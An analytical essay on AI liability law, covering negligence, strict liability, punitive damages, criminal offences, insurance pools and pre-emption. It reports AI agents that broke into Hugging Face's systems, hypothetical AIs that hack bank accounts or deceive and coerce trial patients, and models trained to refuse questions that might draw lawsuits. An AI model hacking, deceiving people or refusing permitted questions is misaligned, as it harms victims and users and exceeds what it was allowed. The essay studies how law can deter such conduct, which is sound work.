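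Ramakrishnan wants a similar rule in negligence. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the victim could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He also wants courts to extend developers' duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer. Negligence law often doesn't compensate people for lost money alone, which would leave out many victims of an AI agent that commits fraud.

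The rule would matter most to victims who cannot afford an investigation. Suppose a small firm loses $1 million in an intrusion and has a 60 percent chance of winning a lawsuit, for an expected recovery of $600,000. If it would cost $700,000 to prove how the developer's testing fell short, the firm has no financial reason to sue. It would have one if the rule cut that cost to $200,000. The saving might be smaller in practice, because the developer could still bring experts to show that it had been careful, and the victim would want to answer them.

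Unlike vicarious liability, the rule lets a careful developer defeat a claim, but its limits need more work. A person who hacks a bank on a criminal's instructions also commits a crime, so the rule could also cover a model that did what a criminal user told it to do. Ramakrishnan does not think developers should pay merely because their release made misuse possible, so courts would have to decide which failures to refuse a user count as malfunctions.

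*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in 2025, and it applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

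The law therefore prevents a company from relying on "the machine did it" as its whole defense, but the company can still argue, much as Matthias does, that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. The law also doesn't help a plaintiff prove what anybody knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth. The first allegation requires a court to accept that software can know something. The second is more conventional, but LASST will need evidence that people at OpenAI suspected what the agents might do and chose not to check.

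### How people divide the blame

A jury would have to decide how much the developer, the user and the AI each contributed to the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American adults this question in five online experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a user named Henry Brown asked it for money, then rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100.

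In the first experiment, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it decided on its own to hack the bank. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Brown told it to break into the bank, his blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. The ratings were almost the same whether the AI chose only the method or the goal as well.

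A third experiment swapped the roles. The AI told Brown to make money quickly, and he decided to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at 94 and the AI's at 26, so they judged a human much more harshly than an AI that had made the same choice.

The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the final analysis, added the developer. In the misuse version, Brown ordered the hack. The developer had learned from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment version, the AI chose the hack itself while Brown was out grocery shopping, and the developer had not tested the AI properly.

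| | Causal role, misuse | Blame, misuse | Causal role, misalignment | Blame, misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |

In the misalignment version, participants blamed the developer most. One passage in the paper seems to say they blamed the AI more, but the detailed results show the opposite. Adding the developer reduced Brown's blame in that version from 50 to 36 but hardly changed the AI's.

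Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts autonomously. I don't think the experiments can show that. The developer did something wrong in both versions, either by ignoring a test result or by not testing properly. Matthias's argument is about a developer that did nothing wrong, and none of the experiments included one. The experiments also measured whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame.

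The results suggest that a jury would have little sympathy for a developer that failed to test its model properly. Participants blamed that developer about as much as the one that knew of the danger, although Brown's conduct also differed between the two cases, which makes the comparison less reliable. The way lawyers describe an AI system may also matter. In the fifth experiment, with 160 people, the story divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the hack itself, dividing it this way lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. Real jurors would hear evidence and talk to one another before deciding, and might be harder to sway.

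### A crime without a criminal

Slabe thinks compensation is not enough, because a payment between two companies doesn't publicly condemn what happened. A criminal court can do that, and can also put a company on probation or order it to withdraw a model. Existing criminal law does not fit these cases well. American courts hold a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English courts usually look for a guilty senior manager. If nobody at the company intended or knew about the attack, prosecutors have no guilty mind to attribute to it.

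The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating an AI's conduct as the company's own when the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. In Slabe's description, courts would infer the guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. The proposal has the advantage of using existing crimes. But one intrusion is weak evidence of a pattern, and an investigation that could prove one would be complex and expensive. Slabe also objects that the quality of the company's precautions would not affect its guilt.

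Slabe, a former policy adviser who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, proposes a new offence instead. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed it. Using a model inside the firm would count as deploying it, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The proposal is based on a British law of 2023, which makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

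The offence Slabe proposes would not require anyone to have committed a crime. It therefore goes further than the British offence, which still requires a person to have committed fraud, and further than the penalties Florida's attorney general has proposed for companies whose chatbots contribute to people's crimes. People usually take a conviction to mean that somebody knowingly did wrong or was at least reckless. Slabe accepts that the new offence would in substance be one of negligence, but argues that a company's failure to take precautions is fault enough. That seems reasonable for a company that ignored repeated warnings, but harsh for one that made an ordinary mistake. In a corporate manslaughter case, British prosecutors must show that the organisation fell far below the expected standard.

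The burden of proof makes the offence even harsher, because a company is convicted if the evidence about its precautions is evenly balanced. Slabe defends this on the grounds that the company has the evidence, which is true, and says a responsible lab would have little to worry about. But nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable for a test involving hundreds of agents that can hack. A careful company could be convicted because it kept poor records or because a jury judged its choices with hindsight. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring a gross failure for conviction or by publishing standards for precautions.

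Read literally, the wording of the offence also exempts a company that deploys another firm's model, however careless the company is, because it did not also develop the model. Legislators would probably want to cover both developers and deployers, each for the precautions within its control.

A criminal penalty could also discourage companies from looking for past incidents. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it chose to search for them, and then disclosed them to the public. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. If disclosure could lead to prosecution, a company's lawyers might well advise against a search like Anthropic's. Legislators could reduce the penalty for companies that report incidents promptly, but this would require a separate provision, because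 reporting an intrusion is not a precaution against it.

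## Can liability work when the damage is more than a firm can pay?

A firm worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one, because either would take everything it has. Its shareholders would lose the value of their shares but would normally owe nothing more.

This judgment-proof problem affects which precautions are worth buying for a firm. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would gain from a $50 million safeguard that removed the risk. The firm's expected loss is only $10 million, so it would skip the safeguard if it cared only about money.

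Losses on this scale have happened before. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage. A $100 billion firm could not fully pay for the hurricane and could pay for less than 1 percent of the pandemic. A court might not even award the full amount. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair or socially undesirable.

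### Charging for the smaller incident

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to collect some of the damages for a catastrophe before it happens. *Your AI Breaks It?* starts with strict liability, comparing frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite. But strict liability alone does nothing about insolvency, so *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* adds punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. These "pull forward" the liability a firm could never pay after a catastrophe.

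Weil explains the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. A system that behaves this way might do something much worse if it had more power. Weil would make the company pay for that risk as well as for the patients' injuries.

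For the $100 billion firm, the expected harm is $1 billion and the courts could expect to collect $10 million of it, leaving $0.99 billion uncollectable. If the same conduct has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller incident that the firm can pay for, courts should award $9.9 billion in punitive damages for that incident. The firm would have a 1 in 10 chance of paying this, so its expected payment would be the missing $0.99 billion. The $50 million safeguard would then be worth buying, provided it also prevented the smaller incident.

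Weil's formula divides the punitive damages among the victims:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one victim's punitive award, and N is the expected harm for which courts could never collect damages. CP is that victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the firm's conduct. EP measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average for all such injuries. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1, but if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. Victims of an AI that deceives people would therefore get more than victims of one that misreads a label.

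Suppose the smaller incident does $100 million of harm. It had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, so CT is $10 million. If all the injuries are equally closely tied to the catastrophic risk, a victim who lost $1 million, a tenth of CT, gets a tenth of $0.99 billion, or $99 million. The victims together get $9.9 billion.

Weil suggests that juries could work out CT from the harm the system has actually done. In this example, that would make the damages far too low. The actual harm is $100 million, so the victims together would get only $0.99 billion, and the firm's expected payment before the release would be $99 million. To set damages that deter the right amount, a jury would have to estimate how likely the incident was, as well as how much harm it did.

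### Odds, ratios and warnings

The probability of catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a system could cause one. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If both are 1 in 100, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the combined chance could be wrong by a factor of nine, and the right punitive damages could be anywhere from about $1.1 billion to $89 billion. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct number. He would have jurors choose one that a reasonable person could have reached before the release, without counting the incident as new evidence.

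The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. Weil's $9.9 billion award is 99 times the $100 million in compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, which would reduce the firm's expected payment from $990 million to $90 million.

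Weil has some support in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil's calculation would apply to a careful firm too. A legislature might have more freedom to charge developers a fee before release, but it would still have to estimate the risk.

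The proposal also depends on a smaller incident coming first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Weil concedes that liability works badly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. An engineered epidemic might be the first serious harm caused by a model's knowledge of viruses. The smaller incident also has to be fairly likely. If its chance is only 1 in 200, the right punitive damages are $198 billion, which is more than the firm is worth, so again the firm could not pay in full.

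A firm could also prevent the warning without preventing the catastrophe, for instance by training a model to avoid small, detectable deceptions. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller incident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This limit is sensible, but the jury would have to answer another difficult technical question to apply it.

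Somebody also has to sue. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the sort of warning Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face chose not to go to court. It might have sued if it could have won damages 99 times its losses.

### A strict-liability bill

The Future of Life Institute published another model bill in July 2026, separate from its product-liability bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises it. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of these:

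- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause such harm and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It exempts deployers, universities and users, and voids contracts that make others reimburse the developer. A developer that publishes its model's weights is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims can collect full damages from any one of them.

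Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that there was a defect or carelessness, which helps when the evidence is inside the company. The thresholds could produce odd results. A disaster that kills 99 people falls below the threshold for deaths. But the bill counts harm over any 12 months as well as in a single event, so if courts found that a popular chatbot had caused 100 unrelated suicides in a year, the developer might be strictly liable for all of them.

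The bill would help most with disasters that cost more than $1 billion but no more than the firm can pay. Above that amount, making it easier to win a judgment doesn't produce more money. The institute's summary includes civil penalties, but no compulsory insurance and nothing like Weil's punitive damages.

Courts could reach a similar result without a new law. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI meets the traditional test because some risk remains whatever precautions people take. His main example is the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise it had caused. He admits that the doctrine traditionally covers physical injury and property damage, not stolen data. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have usually applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and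 that under the Third Restatement it does not cover activities in common use. As more companies build dangerous models, the activity may become too common to qualify.

### Pooled insurance

A nuclear reactor accident could also cost more than the reactor's owner can pay. Congress dealt with this problem in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Act caps liability for an accident at the insurance available to the whole industry. Since 2024, owners have had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion.

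A pool like this pays victims quickly and raises far more money than one owner could. But as Kierans and colleagues note, capping liability does not limit the damage. If ten AI developers each promised $50 billion, their pool could cover the damage from Hurricane Katrina four times over, but only about 3 percent of the damage from the pandemic.

The proposal in Lawfare would have AI firms pool responsibility for losses that one of them can't cover, partly so that they monitor each other. The pool's effect on their behaviour may matter more than the money. A developer that might owe $50 billion for a rival's disaster has a strong reason to ask how the rival tests its models. It would also need some power to act on what it learns, such as a right to expel a careless member from the pool.

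Weil wants compulsory insurance too. A Harvard College (2026) notice of a talk he gave in February describes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers could then reward careful developers with lower premiums. However, the Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that expects never to pay for other people's injuries has little reason to insure against them.

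Insurers have been reluctant to offer much cover. A press report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, quotes a description of the danger as "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Correlation is a problem because insurers rely on their customers' accidents happening separately. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million. If all the businesses use the same model and one flaw could affect them all at once, the average cost is still $100 million, but the insurer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $100 billion.

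Some insurers are excluding AI altogether. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let American insurers leave harm from generative AI out of a business's general liability cover. According to the same press report, OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money as "self insurance". That would help it pay ordinary claims but would not add to what victims could collect after a catastrophe, since the money already belongs to the company.

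Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide where to impose strict liability based partly on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for their customers' losses, because a market crash hits everyone at once and an adviser cannot prevent it. An AI catastrophe would be just as hard to insure, but the developer can do much more to prevent it.

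### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the better rule even for very dangerous models, mainly because developers don't capture all the benefits they create. A medical feature might prevent $100 million of harm a year, cause $20 million of harm through plausible but mistaken diagnoses, and earn the developer $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year by offering it, so it would withdraw a feature that does five times as much good as harm. Under negligence, it could keep the feature if offering it was reasonable.

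Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits and let liability deal with the harms. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem. The developer could take the money and still train its model to refuse any question that might lead to a lawsuit. To prevent this, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which hardly any government could manage.

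Limiting strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities would avoid much of this, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably would. A model that finds flaws in complicated code is a harder case, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. The Future of Life Institute's bill mostly avoids this difficulty by defining strict liability largely by how much harm occurs, but it would still discourage a developer from publishing a tool that helped defenders more than attackers.

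He also argues that strict liability gives a firm close to insolvency worse incentives than negligence does. Suppose one way of releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion of damage, and a more profitable way carries a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt a developer with less than $1 trillion, so under strict liability the developer might as well take the extra profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful, in which case it would owe nothing.

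This can be tested with a second example of his, in which a developer has $5 billion and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns show the cost of each set of precautions plus the expected loss.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
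| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic precautions. If a court would accept the advanced ones as reasonable care, negligence gives the firm a reason to choose them, because it can pay $50 million and owe nothing else. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive precautions, which cost an extra $150 million and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. Under that standard, the firm would still do best to buy the basic precautions, unless it expected jurors to give it enough credit for going part of the way. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive precautions, but that incentive can't be enough by itself, because the firm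 would be spending $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million.

Neither rule can make a self-interested firm spend more than it stands to lose. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore add safety requirements that apply before any harm occurs. An inspector can require the comprehensive precautions even though the firm could never pay for the catastrophe.

Weil also objects that negligence liability depends on whether a firm left out some reasonable precaution, so it can't deal with harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also expects that a developer would risk punitive damages if it told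 jurors it had no way to make a dangerous model safe.

### What firms would rather not find out

Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage testing and disclosure applies under both negligence and strict liability, because a plaintiff can use the results against the developer. But in a negligence case, careful testing also helps the developer show that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, reasonable care is no defence, and evidence that the model can cause harm is just as useful to the plaintiff.

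The same pressure could affect how a company releases a model. Suppose a hosted model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a $1 billion cyberattack, and publishing its weights would raise the chance to 3 percent. Victims have an 80 percent chance of proving which model the attacker used if it was hosted, because the developer keeps logs, but only a 20 percent chance if the weights are public. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $8 million for the hosted release and $6 million for the open one, so the release that is three times as likely to enable the attack costs it less. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for a reasonable hosted release but could still expect to pay $6 million for a careless open one.

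The punitive damages Weil proposes could also discourage testing, because a developer's own evaluations would help a jury calculate a larger award. He partly guards against this by counting what the developer reasonably should have known, as well as what it did know. But a plaintiff would then have to show what the missing tests would have revealed.

### Contracts instead of lawsuits

The policy writer Dean Ball worries that unlimited lawsuits could seriously damage the American software industry. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he favors having customers and developers divide most risks by contract. AI systems could negotiate the terms, so that a florist gets generous protection and a hospital, whose uses are riskier, gets less. Developers who took part would be shielded from tort claims. Businesses would know in advance what they would receive if a model failed, instead of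 depending on what Ball calls the "casino dynamics" of lawsuits.

Relying on contracts could work well for two businesses that know what they are agreeing to. It works much less well for bystanders. As a reader pointed out in reply to Ball's essay, someone whose bank account an AI agent empties has no contract with the developer. Ball says contracts could include compensation for third parties, and legislators could set minimum terms. But third parties would not be there to negotiate, so their protection would depend almost entirely on those minimums.

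Ball accepts that contracts probably can't deal with catastrophes. He doubts that lawsuits can either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. For these risks he suggests pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards narrowly aimed at preventing catastrophes. He would also consider a compromise in which developers that follow a regulator's rules or recognised best practices are protected from most lawsuits (a "safe harbor").

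### Shields and federal pre-emption

Early drafts of California's SB 813 contained a version of that compromise. They would have given developers certified by approved private bodies a defence when people sued over injuries or damaged property. Certification could secure the comprehensive precautions in Ramakrishnan's example, which liability could not, but only if it required them. If it required just the basic ones, the defence would remove the firm's remaining reason to do more.

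A bill in Illinois proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harms. Such a shield would do little to change a $100 billion firm's incentive to prevent a $10 trillion disaster, because the firm could never pay more than a small fraction of the damage. But it could greatly weaken the firm's incentive to prevent a $20 billion disaster, which the firm could pay for in full. The fact that firms can't pay for the worst disasters is therefore a poor argument for protecting them from liability for disasters they can afford.

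In 2025, Congress also considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) opposed the moratorium, arguing that it would replace emerging ways of holding developers accountable with a regulatory vacuum. The paper was a reply to Kevin Frazier, who argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

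An executive order cannot by itself abolish a state's tort law. An act of Congress could, but its effect would depend on the wording. A ban on state laws written specifically for AI might stop a state from adopting the Future of Life Institute's bill while still allowing ordinary negligence claims. A broader ban could block those claims too. Unless Congress created a federal claim to replace them, victims might then be unable to recover damages even from a firm that could afford them.
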